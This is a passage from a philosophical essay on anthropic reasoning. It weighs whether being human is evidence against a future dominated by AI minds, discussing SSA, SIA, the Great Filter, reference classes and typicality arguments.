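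Leslie disputes the no-outsider requirement, and Bostrom thinks Leslie is mistaken. But even if Bostrom is right, the calculation offers little help with AI minds, since nobody knows how many civilisations go on to build them. So anyone who wants to keep the 90% has to rely on SIA or some other objection.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, argues that when the sizes of other civilisations are uncertain, even SIA does not restore the prior. He imagines twenty balls in ten urns, numbered from 1 within each urn. You draw a ball at random and it is a 3. If all twenty balls were in one urn, there would be only one 3, whereas if they were spread over five urns with at least three in each, there would be five, so the draw favours the second arrangement by five to one. In the same way, Simpson says, a low birth rank favours many small civilisations over a few large ones, and ours is then probably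 small too. He arrives at the same forecast as Gott's rule, with a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2% a year over the coming century.

This result depends on the prior. Simpson treats the total number of observers in the universe as independent of how they are divided into civilisations, so if civilisations are larger, there must be fewer of them and therefore fewer people with our birth rank. One could instead treat the number of civilisations as independent of their size. Larger civilisations would then add people with later ranks without removing anyone from ours, and there would be no shift under SIA. The second approach seems better for AI minds, because a civilisation that builds trillions of them does not reduce the number of planets on which life arose.

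### Influence as evidence

Mogensen thinks our influence is a reason to expect a short future, though he accepts that our birth rank is not. He starts from Carl Sagan's idea that we live in a "time of perils", in which humanity can now destroy itself but has not yet secured its survival by spreading to other planets. If so, people alive now can affect whether an enormous number of later people exist. He measures a person's importance by the largest expected difference, for better or worse, that any action open to her would make to the value of history. Someone who could reduce the risk of extinction is important by this measure even if she never tries.

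In his example, 100 billion people will ever live if humanity dies out during the time of perils, and 100 trillion if it survives. In either case, the most important people who ever live are the 10 billion alive during that time. They make up a tenth of the smaller total and a ten-thousandth of the larger one. Under SSA, being one of them is a thousand times more probable if humanity dies out soon, so learning that you are one raises a 5% chance of early extinction to about 98%.

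Mogensen writes about human extinction, but the same reasoning applies to AI minds. Suppose the 10 billion people alive around now have more influence than anyone else over what minds the future contains. They are a tenth of all minds in the human-only future and about a ten-thousandth in the AI-majority future. The first share is 1,001 times the second, so under SSA the 90% probability of the AI-majority future falls to 0.9%.

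SIA cancelled the other shift, but Mogensen argues that it cannot cancel this one, because you have already used it to offset the evidence from your location. Before you think about your influence, you know that you are here now, in a place and time that exactly one person occupies whichever future is real. A person picked at random is much less likely to be the one in that spot if more people exist, so this knowledge favours the smaller future and cancels the boost that SIA gives the larger one. Your birth rank then adds nothing, because your location already implies that you come before everyone who would exist only in the larger future. Your influence does not follow from your being here now, so he counts it as further evidence for the smaller future. He says that SIA could offset the evidence from either your location or your influence, but that using it to offset both would count it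 twice.

The arithmetic seems to contradict him. Even if new evidence doesn't follow from what you already know, it is worthless if what you know makes it equally probable on both hypotheses. In the running example, your location puts you among the 100 billion humans who live in either future. Ten billion of them are influential in either future, so the chance that the person in your location is influential is one in ten in both. The AI minds occupy other places and times, so they do not change that chance. Learning that you are influential therefore should not lower the 90% again. The shortcut gives the same result, since both futures contain the same 10 billion influential humans.

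Someone who reasons by SSA alone still has the original shift from being human, but learning that she is influential does not lower the 0.9% any further. Mogensen considers ways that people who accept his argument could make our position more ordinary. They could suppose that every later century will be as dangerous as this one. But at a risk of 15% a century, humanity would more likely than not be extinct within 450 years, so this hardly avoids the gloomy conclusion. He leans towards the view that we have almost no influence over the long-run future, because the problems may be so large and complicated that nothing an individual does alters the odds. A person could then expect a vast future, but she would have to accept that she can do nothing to bring it about or prevent it.

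### An empty sky

SIA restores the 90% only if the two hypotheses imply equal numbers of people in our situation. The running example is set up to meet this condition, but it doesn't cover other planets. Carlsmith, who thinks SIA is the better rule, warns that it too poses a problem for the idea that we live very early in a civilisation that will fill the accessible universe.

The best-known reason starts from the observation that, of a great many stars, none seems to have produced a civilisation that spread far enough for us to notice. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, if life or intelligence rarely arises, or ahead of us, if civilisations at our stage nearly always die out or fail to spread.

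Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that SIA strongly favours a barrier ahead of us. Suppose that one star in a trillion produces a civilisation that spreads through space. If the barrier is early, perhaps one star in a trillion reaches our stage and all of the resulting civilisations spread. If it is late, one star in a million might reach our stage, and one in a million of those civilisations might spread. The sky would look equally empty in both cases, but the late barrier allows a million times as many civilisations like ours, so under SIA even odds become a million to one in its favour.

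This shift remains after you learn that you are human. In the doomsday argument, the extra people all come after us, so they make our position rarer without changing how many people occupy it. Here, the extra people are in our own position, on other planets. Hanson accepted the argument and wrote in *Very Bad News* that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to human survival and become much more interested in building better refuges.

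In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace argues that AI is low on the list of late barriers, contrary to what one might expect. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread across the galaxy would be as visible as a thriving civilisation. If civilisations like ours often ended that way, the empty sky would mean that few of them ever arose, and SIA counts against hypotheses on which few arose. Grace concludes that peaceful colonisation of space and horrible colonisation by an unfriendly AI are both less likely than we thought.

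This could bring back the result that SIA was supposed to avoid. Suppose that every AI-majority future involves visible expansion, and that civilisations like ours must be a thousand times rarer to fit the empty sky if they lead to such futures than if they stay human-only. The human-only hypothesis then implies a thousand times as many people in our situation. The odds of nine to one in favour of the AI-majority future become nine to a thousand, and its probability falls from 90% to about 0.9%. SSA gave the same figure for a different reason.

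Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* quotes a similar case from Jay Olson and Toby Ord about the speed of expansion. In it, you hear two equally convincing lectures, one suggesting that civilisations can expand at no more than a tenth of the speed of light, the other that they can reach nine tenths. If expansion is slower, about a thousand times as many civilisations could have reached our stage by now without being overrun. Under SIA you should therefore be 99.9% sure of the slower speed, even though you have learned nothing about engineering.

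*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument ignores time, since we know roughly how old the galaxy is and any argument about the filter depends on when civilisations arise. If most civilisations reach our stage at about the same time as we do, the sky will be empty now whether or not they later expand, so SIA can favour a crowded galaxy without predicting that its civilisations will fail. But this requires that very few reached our stage much earlier. If many had already reached it a few million years ago, they would have had time to spread across the galaxy, and their absence would again suggest a barrier ahead.

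Drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, Xu replies that SIA would instead favour widespread expansion if advanced civilisations simulate enough people with experiences like ours.

Even if AI is a minor barrier, it could still be very dangerous. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI) allows that intelligent life might have a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of arising on a given planet, and then only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of powerful AI. AI would then be a terrible threat to the few civilisations that got that far, but would explain almost none of the silence. Someone who rejects SIA can take this possibility seriously, but accepting SIA means giving it very little weight, because a universe in which life is so rare contains very few people like us.

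Grace's argument is also about expansion into space, and an AI-majority future need not involve any. A thousand AI minds for each human might all run on computers in our solar system. Their civilisation could then be as hard to see from other stars as one that never built them, so the empty sky would be no evidence that such civilisations are rare, and SIA would not change the 90%.

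## The case that AI minds are not among those one might have been

A person who rejects SIA can keep the 90% if she reasons by SSA but leaves AI minds out of her reference class. The class then has the same 100 billion members in both futures, all of them human. The likelihood of being human is therefore 1 in both futures, so being human is no evidence about which future is real, however many AI minds one of them adds.

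SIA and a humans-only class agree about the running example, but they disagree when the number of humans varies. Suppose, as before, that 100 billion humans live if machines replace us and 10 trillion live if they don't, and that you are among the first 100 billion. If your class contains only humans, the probability of being that early is 1 in the future with machines and 1 in 100 in the future without them. This raises odds of nine to one in favour of the machine future to 900 to one, or about 99.9%, whereas SIA leaves them at nine to one. With a humans-only class, being an early human is therefore evidence for an AI-majority future. Bostrom allows for something similar in *The Doomsday Argument*. He writes that if our posthuman successors belong to a different reference class, the argument shows only that the change to them will probably come before vastly more humans have lived than have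 lived so far.

### Why AI minds might not count

AI minds may be too different from us to belong in our reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the last chapter of his book, Bostrom points out that the doomsday argument works only if the people of the distant future share our reference class. They may have quite different beliefs, care about different questions and think with different neural or computational structures. In that case, he considers it a very strong assumption to include them. He is writing about our descendants, but the point applies at least as well to machines, which have no biological ancestors.

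Some AI minds, however, might be very like ours. *Observation Selection Theory* describes how someone could scan a human brain in detail and simulate its neurons on a computer. If the result had the person's memories and desires, running on silicon would be a poor reason to exclude it from the minds one might have been. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument gives more reason to doubt that huge numbers of people will live in states like ours than to doubt that humanity will continue in some form. By the same reasoning, being human counts more heavily against a future full of simulated human minds than against one full of minds unlike any human's.

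Another reason to exclude AI minds from those one might have been is that they would know they were not human. Bostrom suggests that one might reason by the rule that would lead the largest expected fraction of the observer-moments applying it to the right answer. Observers who already know the answer are not really applying such a rule, so they may not need to count. He has in mind people who live after an event that earlier people were trying to predict. AI minds in the AI-majority future are in a similar position, because they can infer from their own existence that the human-only future did not happen. Bostrom sees two difficulties. It is hard to say when two observers are following the same rule, and working out which rule would do best requires the probabilities that the rule is supposed to supply.

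This argument also weakens with more than two possible futures. An AI mind might not know whether AI minds will outnumber humans by ten to one or a thousand to one. It would have to reason about that from its own position, much as a human does, which seems to put it back in the class.

A human might object that she is essentially human and so could never have been an AI. Saul Kripke argued that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg, which would support this objection if he is right. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, by Bostrom, discusses a similar objection from Mark Greenberg. Greenberg argues that we are necessarily alive at the time we consider our place in history, so people who are not alive now drop out of the comparison. Bostrom replies that anyone thinking at a given time must be alive then, but she can still be wrong or ignorant about what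 time it is. He also denies that SSA implies that a person living now could have been a sixteenth-century human. In his view, SSA specifies only the probability she should assign to being in each position if a hypothesis is true.

If Kripke is right, a foundling could not have had different biological parents. But if she doesn't know who they were, and knows that 90 of the 100 babies left at her hospital had local parents, she can still be 90% confident that hers were local. So what she could have been doesn't settle what she should believe about her origins. Unlike the foundling, who doesn't know her parents, we already know that we are human, so the objection has to rest on that knowledge rather than on our essence. It then faces Bostrom's earlier reply that a ball remains a random draw after you have read its number.

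### When some AI minds count

These grounds might exclude most AI minds without excluding all of them. Suppose that a share k of the AI minds belongs to your reference class. The AI-majority future has 1,000 AI minds for each human, so its part of the class contains 1,000k AI minds for each human. Humans then make up one in 1 + 1,000k of the class, and this is the likelihood of being human in that future. In the human-only future the likelihood is still 1. The odds on the AI-majority future, which began at nine to one, become:

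9 × 1/(1 + 1,000k)

| Share of AI minds in the class (k) | AI minds in the class for each human | Probability of the AI-majority future |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 82% |
| 0.8% | 8 | 50% |
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Suppose there are a thousand AI minds for each human, and eight in every thousand are sufficiently like us. A forecaster who began 90% confident that most minds will be artificial, and who then counts being human as evidence, ends at even odds. If there were a million AI minds for each human, eight in every million would have the same effect. So someone who dismisses this evidence because AI minds differ from ours has to expect that almost none of them will resemble us, even though people may deliberately build some that do.

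One can also read k as a weight. Each AI mind would then count as, say, a thousandth of a member, instead of one in a thousand counting as a full member, and the arithmetic would be the same. Bostrom's theory allows such weights for different kinds of experience.

But k is the share of AI minds that belong to the class, not your confidence that they belong. If exactly half of them belong, the 90% falls to about 1.8%. If you think it equally likely that all of them belong and that none do, you might average the results for those two cases, 0.9% and 90%, to get about 45%. There is no agreed way to handle uncertainty about which class is right, but doubt about whether AI minds belong at all clearly lowers the forecast less than certainty that half of them do.

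### Bostrom's observer-moments

Bostrom's own solution replaces observers with observer-moments. Under his strong self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. Suppose the only person who ever exists spends two hours in one room and then an hour in another, and amnesia keeps him from ever knowing how long he has been there. At any moment, he should assign a probability of two thirds to being in the first room.

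The new assumption matters when the number of observers is uncertain. Bostrom imagines a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails, it creates one person, who has a black beard. On heads, it creates two people in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Each person spends an hour in the dark, unable to see his beard, and then an hour with the lights on. The coin's two results correspond to our two futures. Someone with a black beard exists on either result, as humans do in either future, but someone with a white beard exists only on heads, as AI minds exist only in the AI-majority future.

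Each hour of a person's life counts as one observer-moment. Suppose first that all observer-moments belong to one class. There are two on tails and four on heads, and in each case only one knows it has a black beard. The likelihood of being that one is therefore a half on tails and a quarter on heads, so a person who sees that his beard is black should lower his probability for heads from a half to a third. The same kind of shift lowers the probability of the AI-majority future from 90% to 0.9%.

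Bostrom avoids the shift by putting the observer-moments in different reference classes. Those in the dark share a class because they are very similar. The moment of knowing one's beard is black has its own class, as does the moment of knowing it is white. Once the black-bearded person sees his beard, every observer-moment in his class includes seeing a black beard, whichever way the coin fell. The likelihood of that observation is therefore 1 on either result, and the probability of heads stays at a half.

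Bostrom argues that the man's beliefs in the dark may not commit him to a probability of a third for heads once the lights come on. In the dark, he thought a black beard was certain on tails and had a probability of a half on heads, so the usual rule for updating would give a third when he sees that his beard is black. But Bostrom points out that the man has lost information as well as gained it. He no longer knows that his present moment is one spent in the dark, and when he now thinks "this moment has a black beard", he is thinking about a different moment, so his earlier probabilities may no longer apply. Bostrom claims only that this makes separate classes permissible, not compulsory.

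Using separate classes can expose a person to a sure loss. In the dark, he should value a ticket that pays a dollar on heads at about 33 cents, if the deal is void should his beard turn out to be white. Once he sees that his beard is black, he should value the same ticket at 50 cents. A bookmaker could buy the ticket from him for 34 cents in the dark and sell it back for 49 cents after he sees his beard, and he would lose 15 cents however the coin had landed. Nobody could exploit a human in this way over AI minds, because she has never been unsure whether she was one. But this also means she has no earlier probabilities that could commit her to the shift.

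Bostrom sums up the theory in a formula that he calls the Observation Equation:

P_α(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P_α(w_σ) / |Ω_σ ∩ Ω(w_σ)|

The symbols have the following meanings:

- α is the observer-moment doing the reasoning, and P_α gives its probabilities.
- h is a hypothesis, and e is all the evidence that α has.
- σ stands for each possible observer-moment that has evidence e and for which h is true. The Σ means that one adds up the results for all of them.
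- w_σ is the possible world in which σ exists, and P_α(w_σ) is the prior for that world.
- Ω_σ is σ's reference class, including members that may never exist, and Ω(w_σ) is the set of all observer-moments in σ's world. The expression under the line is the number of observer-moments that belong to both.
- γ is the same sum taken over every possible observer-moment with evidence e, whether or not h is true. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of rival hypotheses add up to 1.

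This example applies the formula to the two futures, assuming that each mind has one observer-moment and that your only evidence is that you are human. If the class contains only humans, each human in the AI-majority future contributes 0.9 divided by 100 billion, and together they contribute 0.9. Those in the human-only future contribute 0.1, which brings the total to 1, so the AI-majority future keeps its 90% probability. If the class also contains every AI mind, each human in the AI-majority future contributes 0.9 divided by 100.1 trillion, and together they contribute only about 0.0009. The human-only future still contributes 0.1, so the probability of the AI-majority future falls to 0.9%. The formula works with either class, so choosing between them requires other reasons.

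### Randomly formed brains

The simplest reference class contains only the observer-moments that you cannot tell apart from your own. It seems less arbitrary than any other, and it excludes every AI mind that knows it is artificial. Bostrom rejects it because it would make theories of a very large universe impossible to test.

In a large enough universe, whatever experience you pick, matter will occasionally come together by chance to form a brain that briefly has it. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, and Bostrom includes them among what he calls freak observers. Suppose we measure the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the early universe as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. The true value is 2.7 according to one theory and 3.1 according to another. The universe is vast on both theories, so on either one somebody somewhere has exactly our evidence, if only by chance or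 illusion.

If the reference class contains only those with our exact evidence, all its members observe 2.7 whichever theory is true. The likelihood of that observation is then 1 on both theories, so our measurement is no evidence for the theory on which 2.7 is correct, though we want to say that it is. The same would be true of any other measurement, as long as each theory implied that somebody would make it.

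If we used the narrowest reference class, we also couldn't reject a theory on which randomly formed brains are the only observers. Most of these brains would have chaotic experiences, so our orderly experiences should count heavily against the theory. But they can do so only if our class includes some of the brains whose experiences are unlike ours.

Boltzmann proposed that the ordered region around us is a chance fluctuation in a mostly disordered universe. Small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so on his theory most observers should see a much smaller ordered region than we do. Here too, what we see is evidence against the theory only if our reference class includes observers who see something different.

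Bostrom shows that a class only slightly wider than the narrowest is enough to deal with randomly formed brains, so they are not a reason to include AI minds. To test the two theories about temperature, for example, the class can include observers whose experiences are almost exactly like ours except that they read a different temperature. On one theory nearly all of them read 2.7, and on the other very few do. A class of all humans, anywhere in the universe, would also work for this comparison, since it includes experimenters who got other results.

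A class based on biology or ancestry faces a different problem. Bostrom argues that your class must include every observer you cannot tell apart from yourself, because leaving one out gives zero probability to a possibility you have no grounds to rule out. A class limited to people born of humans would break this rule. It would exclude a randomly formed brain with no parents and no human body, as well as an AI mind, even if their experiences exactly matched yours.

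Bostrom uses another case to show that the class should sometimes include observers who are plainly different from you. You are one of three people in separate rooms, and each of you can see the colour of your own beard. Under one theory, two of the beards are black, and under another, which starts out equally probable, only one is. You see that yours is black. Bostrom thinks you should now give a probability of two thirds to the theory with two black beards. You get this answer if all three people belong to your class, but if only people with black beards belong, your probability stays at one half.

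A humans-only class gives a similarly odd answer if we replace the beards with kinds of mind. Suppose 1,001 minds exist. On one theory, 1,000 are human and one is artificial, and on the other, one is human and 1,000 are artificial. If you find that you are human, it seems natural to favour the theory on which nearly all minds are human, but with a humans-only class your finding doesn't change the odds between the two theories.

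A defender could say that the difference between humans and machines matters in a way that beard colour does not. She could also say that the AI minds in this case are as unsure as she is about which theory is true, so they belong to her reference class here but not when she compares the two futures. Bostrom lets the class vary with the situation, so he could accept this answer in principle. But he also says that a person cannot use several classes at once for the same piece of reasoning. The defender would need to explain why these are different pieces of reasoning, but a forecast that includes several possible numbers of AI minds seems to combine them.

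### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Leslie thinks one can choose the reference class to suit the question. If you draw a ball from an urn and want to know how many red balls it holds, you can decide whether to count dark pink as red. Similarly, he thinks it is acceptable either to count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human or to exclude them. He also thought the choice would hardly matter for the next few centuries, because people were unlikely to transfer human thought to machines they would call human in that time. Bostrom answers that many people who have studied the question expect machines with human-level thought much sooner.

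The urn comparison fails when two classes lead to different answers to the same question. Bostrom imagines that humans will survive exactly as long as there are people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. You start with a 25% probability that both groups will die out before 2100. Reasoning as a random member of one group would then give you a different probability than reasoning as a random member of the other, because the groups have different numbers of earlier and later members. Similarly, the probability of the same AI-majority future is 90% if you use a humans-only class and 0.9% if you use a class of all minds.

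Leslie replies that adjusting the prior can prevent absurd results. Suppose your reference class contains only people born in the same week as you or later. If humanity lasted another century, you would be extraordinarily early in that class, but Leslie says the prior probability of extinction in that week is so tiny that you need not worry. Bostrom objects that the prior has to come from the ordinary evidence, so a number chosen to cancel the effect of a strange class isn't a prior. With any given prior, different classes still lead to different results.

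A class can also be arbitrary because it takes for granted the fact meant to serve as evidence. Carter has argued that if intelligent life could arise only through many improbable steps, it would most likely have appeared near the end of the period in which Earth can support life. It appeared well before the end, so there were probably few such steps. Restricting the class to observers who believe their planet is about 4.5 billion years old would block this inference, since they would all find themselves on a planet of that age however many steps evolution needed. Bostrom sees no good reason to adopt such a class. Critics of a humans-only class can say that it blocks the argument about AI minds in much the same way, since everyone in it is human by definition.

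Bostrom answers that a difference between observers has to be relevant to justify putting them in different classes. Someone who knows which way the coin fell is in a different position from someone who is trying to guess, which gives some reason to separate them. But he acknowledges that the results shaped his theory. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, he says that he used what he had learned about SSA's paradoxes to build a revised rule that avoids both the paradoxes and the doomsday argument.

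Absurd consequences are a reasonable ground for rejecting a principle, and in some of Bostrom's thought experiments a class of all observers seems to have them. But the claim that AI minds will never greatly outnumber humans is not absurd, and plenty of people who have never heard of SSA believe it. So anyone who wants to leave AI minds out of the class needs to rely on those thought experiments or on a relevant difference between minds. If she leaves them out only to keep the 90%, she has assumed what she was trying to show.

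Bostrom ends up with a reference class between the extremes. It must be wide enough to let us test theories of a large universe, and he would prefer it to be narrow enough to avoid the paradoxes. He suspects that the choice within these limits will always be partly subjective. Reasonable people can start with different priors about ordinary matters, and he sees no reason why they should agree more closely about their own place in the world.

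He also proposes that an anthropic argument is more rigorous the more reference classes it works with. The argument that we are not randomly formed brains works with almost any class. The doomsday argument needs a very inclusive one, so anyone who doesn't already accept such a class need not accept the argument. By this standard, the argument that our being human points to fewer AI minds is weak unless those minds are very like ours. But the standard doesn't support a humans-only class either. Someone who includes every AI mind and ends at 0.9% may be as reasonable as someone who excludes them all and stays at 90%.

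### Doing without reference classes

In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Brian Tomasik argues that reference classes don't correspond to anything in physics. To use one, you have to know what counts as an observer, and he doubts there is a sharp answer. He asks whether a computer program that prints one of its own variables is an observer, or whether two facing mirrors are. If consciousness has no clear boundary, there may be no fact about how many AI minds a future contains.

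He first tries giving equal probability to being each of the agents you cannot distinguish from yourself. This works when you know what the universe contains and want to know where in it you are. If the universe has some regions where the true temperature is 2.7 and others where it is 3.1, far more agents with your evidence live in regions of the first kind, so you probably do too. But you cannot use this method to decide between two theories about the whole universe if somebody has your evidence under both. Bostrom rejected the narrowest class because of the same problem.

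Tomasik then suggests treating what you observe as a random sample of all the physical stuff that exists, instead of treating yourself as a random observer. In a toy example, two hypotheses each describe a few strings of 0s and 1s, and you see only three consecutive digits, 111. That sequence makes up 1 of the 14 three-digit stretches under the first hypothesis and 5 of the 13 under the second. Seeing 111 therefore favours the second hypothesis by about 5.4 to one, and you can calculate this without deciding which parts of the strings are observers.

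This method avoids the doomsday argument, because the amount of physical stuff is the same whether or not humans die out. It would also leave the 90% unchanged if we measure stuff by mass or volume. The matter that makes up the AI minds in one future still exists in the other, perhaps as rock, so human brains are the same fraction of all matter in both. But Tomasik is not sure that mass or volume is the right measure, and also considers counting computations. If only the computations done by brains and computers counted, the AI-majority future could contain many more of them, and being human would again be evidence against it.

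Tomasik's method avoids penalising futures with more minds only by penalising universes with more empty space. This leads to a strange conclusion, which he credits to Adrian Hutter. Suppose two theories agree on which people exist, but one says that the universe is 10¹⁰⁰ times larger and that all the extra space is empty. Even if physicists considered the theories equally likely, the method would let us be practically certain that the smaller universe is real without further experiments, because our observations make up a far smaller fraction of the larger one.

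In a note from February 2015, Tomasik calls most of this reasoning partly confused. He came to think that you should regard yourself as all of your copies at once and use ordinary priors to decide between hypotheses. The 90% is such a prior, so on his later view being human gives you no reason to change it.

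## The case that an improbable position is not by itself evidence

If you roll a fair die ten times, the chance of getting the sequence 1642346124 is about one in 60 million. The chance of getting 5555555555 is the same, yet only the second would make most people suspect the die. *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?* (Baras 2019) uses a pair like this to show that low probability alone does not call for an explanation. Critics of the argument about AI minds similarly say that even if humans would be only one in 1,001 of all minds in the AI-majority future, that number does not by itself count against such a future.

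Three claims are distinct here: that being human is improbable if the AI-majority future is real, that it is surprising, and that it is evidence against that future. Pereira needs the third claim, which does not follow from the first.

### A winning ticket

Suppose Ann holds one of a million lottery tickets, and she wins. Her chance of winning a fair draw was one in a million. Whether her win is evidence of cheating depends on how you think the organisers might have cheated. If you suspect they rigged the draw for one of the ticket holders but have no idea which one, Ann's chance of winning under that hypothesis is still one in a million, so her win isn't evidence either way. But if you suspect they rigged it for Ann, her win is a million times more probable under that hypothesis than in a fair draw.

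Even then, the conclusion depends on the prior. If Ann is a stranger and you thought the chance of a plot in her favour was one in a billion, her win raises that chance only to about one in a thousand. If she is the organiser's sister and you began at one in ten thousand, you should now be 99% sure of a plot.

The philosopher Paul Horwich uses a similar idea to explain surprise in *Probability and Evidence* (2016, first published in 1982). In a passage Baras quotes, he proposes that an event is surprising only if it substantially lowers the probability of the circumstances that made it seem improbable. This happens when an alternative view of the circumstances, implausible at first, would make the event highly probable. Ten fives in a row, for example, are surprising because the die might be loaded. Horwich rejects the view that surprise is just the violation of an expectation, because an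 explosion of the moon would surprise people who had never thought about the possibility.

Baras finds two accounts in this passage. In one, a surprising event casts doubt on what you believed about the circumstances, and in the other, a competing hypothesis would explain the event. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that a die is fair, and you see a result that has a 90% probability if the die is loaded but only a 1% probability overall. The competing hypothesis explains the result very well, yet your confidence that the die is fair falls only to 91%. Horwich told Baras that the account based on doubt is his official one.

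Neither account fits every use of the word "surprise". *A Surprise for Horwich (and Some Advocates of the Fine-Tuning Argument)* (2012) argues that Horwich's definition misses important features of surprise, and Baras remarks that he would be very surprised to win a million dollars in a lottery but would have no reason to doubt that he won by chance. We therefore can't judge whether being human is evidence by whether we feel surprised to be human.

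Being human meets Horwich's condition if its probability in the AI-majority future is 1/1,001. It then lowers the probability of that future from 90% to 0.9%, and the human-only future, which started at 10%, would make being human certain. An improbable position is not by itself evidence, but this does not answer Pereira, because he has a rival hypothesis, the human-only future, that is much less far-fetched than a plot to enrich Ann. To resist his argument, a critic has to show that being human is at least as probable in the AI-majority future as in the human-only one.

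### Which fact is the evidence

"Some humans live before the AI minds" is true in both futures, so it is not evidence for either. But under SSA, "I am one of those humans" is much less probable in the AI-majority future. Whether being human counts as evidence against that future therefore depends largely on which statement a person should treat as her evidence.

It is usually better to use the more specific statement. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, another chapter of his book, Bostrom discusses the philosopher Ian Hacking's example of a gambler who walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that evening. This would be reasonable if he knew only that a double six had come up at some point, since more rolls make at least one double six more probable. But he knows that this particular roll was a double six, and the chance of that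 was one in 36 however many rolls came before it.

Bostrom adds that the gambler would have reason to believe there had been many earlier rolls if he had been kept outside until a double six came up. His conclusion should depend on how he came to be watching as well as on what he saw. Similarly, "I am human" is more specific than "there are humans", but the extra detail favours one future over another only if there was some chance of finding oneself to be something else.

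### Humans and Jovians

The physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, deny that there was any such chance. They compare two theories about the solar system. On theory A, intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere and greatly outnumber humans, because Jupiter is so much larger than Earth. On theory B, there are no such beings. They think it would be absurd to reject theory A just because it makes humans atypical. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, gives a numerical version of the example. If the theories start out equally probable and over 99% of intelligent observers are Jovians on theory A, then assuming that we are typical leaves less than a 1% chance that Jovians exist, even though nobody has looked for them.

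*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* had used a similar case the year before, with 10¹² humans and 10¹⁶ beings on Jupiter. All these examples have the same structure as the two futures, except that the Jovians would be alive now.

Hartle and Srednicki locate the mistake in the likelihood. Let H be the number of humans, which we know, and J the number of Jovians, which we don't. They calculate the likelihood of our data on a theory T as:

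P(data | T) = Σ P(H, J | T)

The Σ means that one adds up the probabilities for every possible number of Jovians. The total is simply the probability that there are H humans, so the number of Jovians makes no difference. The calculation they reject multiplies each term by the share of intelligent beings who are human:

P(data | T) = Σ [H / (H + J)] × P(H, J | T)

Replace the Jovians with AI minds, and the first formula leaves the AI-majority future at 90%, while the second lowers it to 0.9%.

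Hartle and Srednicki say the extra factor would be correct if someone had picked an intelligent being at random from the whole solar system and found that it was human. Nobody has done this. Intelligent beings on Earth noticed that they exist, called themselves humans and counted themselves. Hartle and Srednicki use the term "selection fallacy" for calculating as though a random process had chosen us when we have no evidence of one.

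They add that both of them are human. If noticing this were like a random draw, they should apply the factor twice, which seems clearly wrong. In the AI-majority future, the chance of drawing two humans would be about one in a million. But this objection is weaker than it looks, because a person who reasons by SSA treats only herself as a random pick. Given that she is human, the colleague who shares her office is almost certain to be human too, so she has no reason to apply the factor again.

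Hartle and Srednicki allow people to favour theories that make us typical, as long as they do so openly through their priors. One could, for example, make each theory's prior proportional to the share of intelligent beings who would be human if the theory were true. They regard this as mere personal preference. They also point out that Christiaan Huygens assumed that Earth is a typical planet when he argued in 1698 that other planets have inhabitants and something like water.

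They also claim that no observations support the assumption that we are typical. Simpson answers that anyone can gather such observations in a few minutes by listing facts about themselves and comparing them with the world's population, and that they will probably find they are fairly typical. But this only shows that a person is typical among humans. No survey has compared humans with AI minds that do not yet exist, so Simpson has to rely on a thought experiment to extend the claim to observers on other worlds.

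### Existing and observing

In *Typicality Defended*, the physicist Page (2007) agrees that no process selected us but thinks we should calculate as though one had. Hartle and Srednicki take our evidence to be that our data exist somewhere, whereas Page takes it to be that we observe them. In his example, an observer in one region of the universe sees result D₁, and an observer in each of 999 other regions sees D₂. Both results certainly exist, so the probabilities that they exist add up to 2. But nobody sees both at once, so the probabilities of observing them should add up to 1. If the regions count equally, these probabilities are 0.001 for D₁ and 0.999 for D₂.

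His numbers are close to those of the AI-majority future, which has one human for every thousand AI minds. That future certainly contains both humans and AI minds, but each individual is only one or the other.

In a large enough universe, every possible observation is made by someone. This problem led Bostrom to reject the narrowest reference class, and it is Page's main reason for using the probability of observing something. Hartle and Srednicki accept that our data cannot help us choose between theories on which those data certainly exist somewhere. Page objects that a theory on which every possible observation occurs somewhere would then fit any evidence perfectly.

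This is a serious problem for Hartle and Srednicki's rule, but solving it does not require the figure of 1/1,001. Page says his argument works with any well-defined set of possible observations, as long as their probabilities add up to 1. One set he mentions contains all the bodies of data that a human scientific community might have. That set can be used to test theories of a very large universe, and because it contains only human data, the AI-majority future keeps its 90%. Page prefers to include every possible conscious perception, which would bring in the AI minds. His requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 does not settle which set to use.

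He also doesn't think a low likelihood is enough to reject a theory. If you were the only conscious being, your experience would be far more typical of all experience than it is in a world of billions. Yet hardly anyone is a solipsist, because the theory that other people are real is much simpler and has a much higher prior. Someone with strong enough reasons to expect an AI-majority future could defend it the same way.

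### An astronomer and her fellow citizens

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007) argue in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* that we should assume we are typical in any class we belong to unless we have evidence to the contrary. Their reason is practical, since more members of a class win than lose if everyone in it bets this way.

One of their examples shows that "I am one of them" can be evidence even for people who agree about everything else. Suppose the universe contains equal numbers of large and small civilisations. Each has exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows the size of their own civilisation until the astronomer makes a certain observation. Before then, an astronomer and an ordinary citizen have the same information about the universe and differ only in knowing who they are. The astronomer should assign a probability of one half to living in a large civilisation, since half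 of all astronomers do. The citizen should assign a higher probability, since most citizens live in large civilisations. If the large civilisations have a thousand members and the small ones ten, that probability is about 99%.

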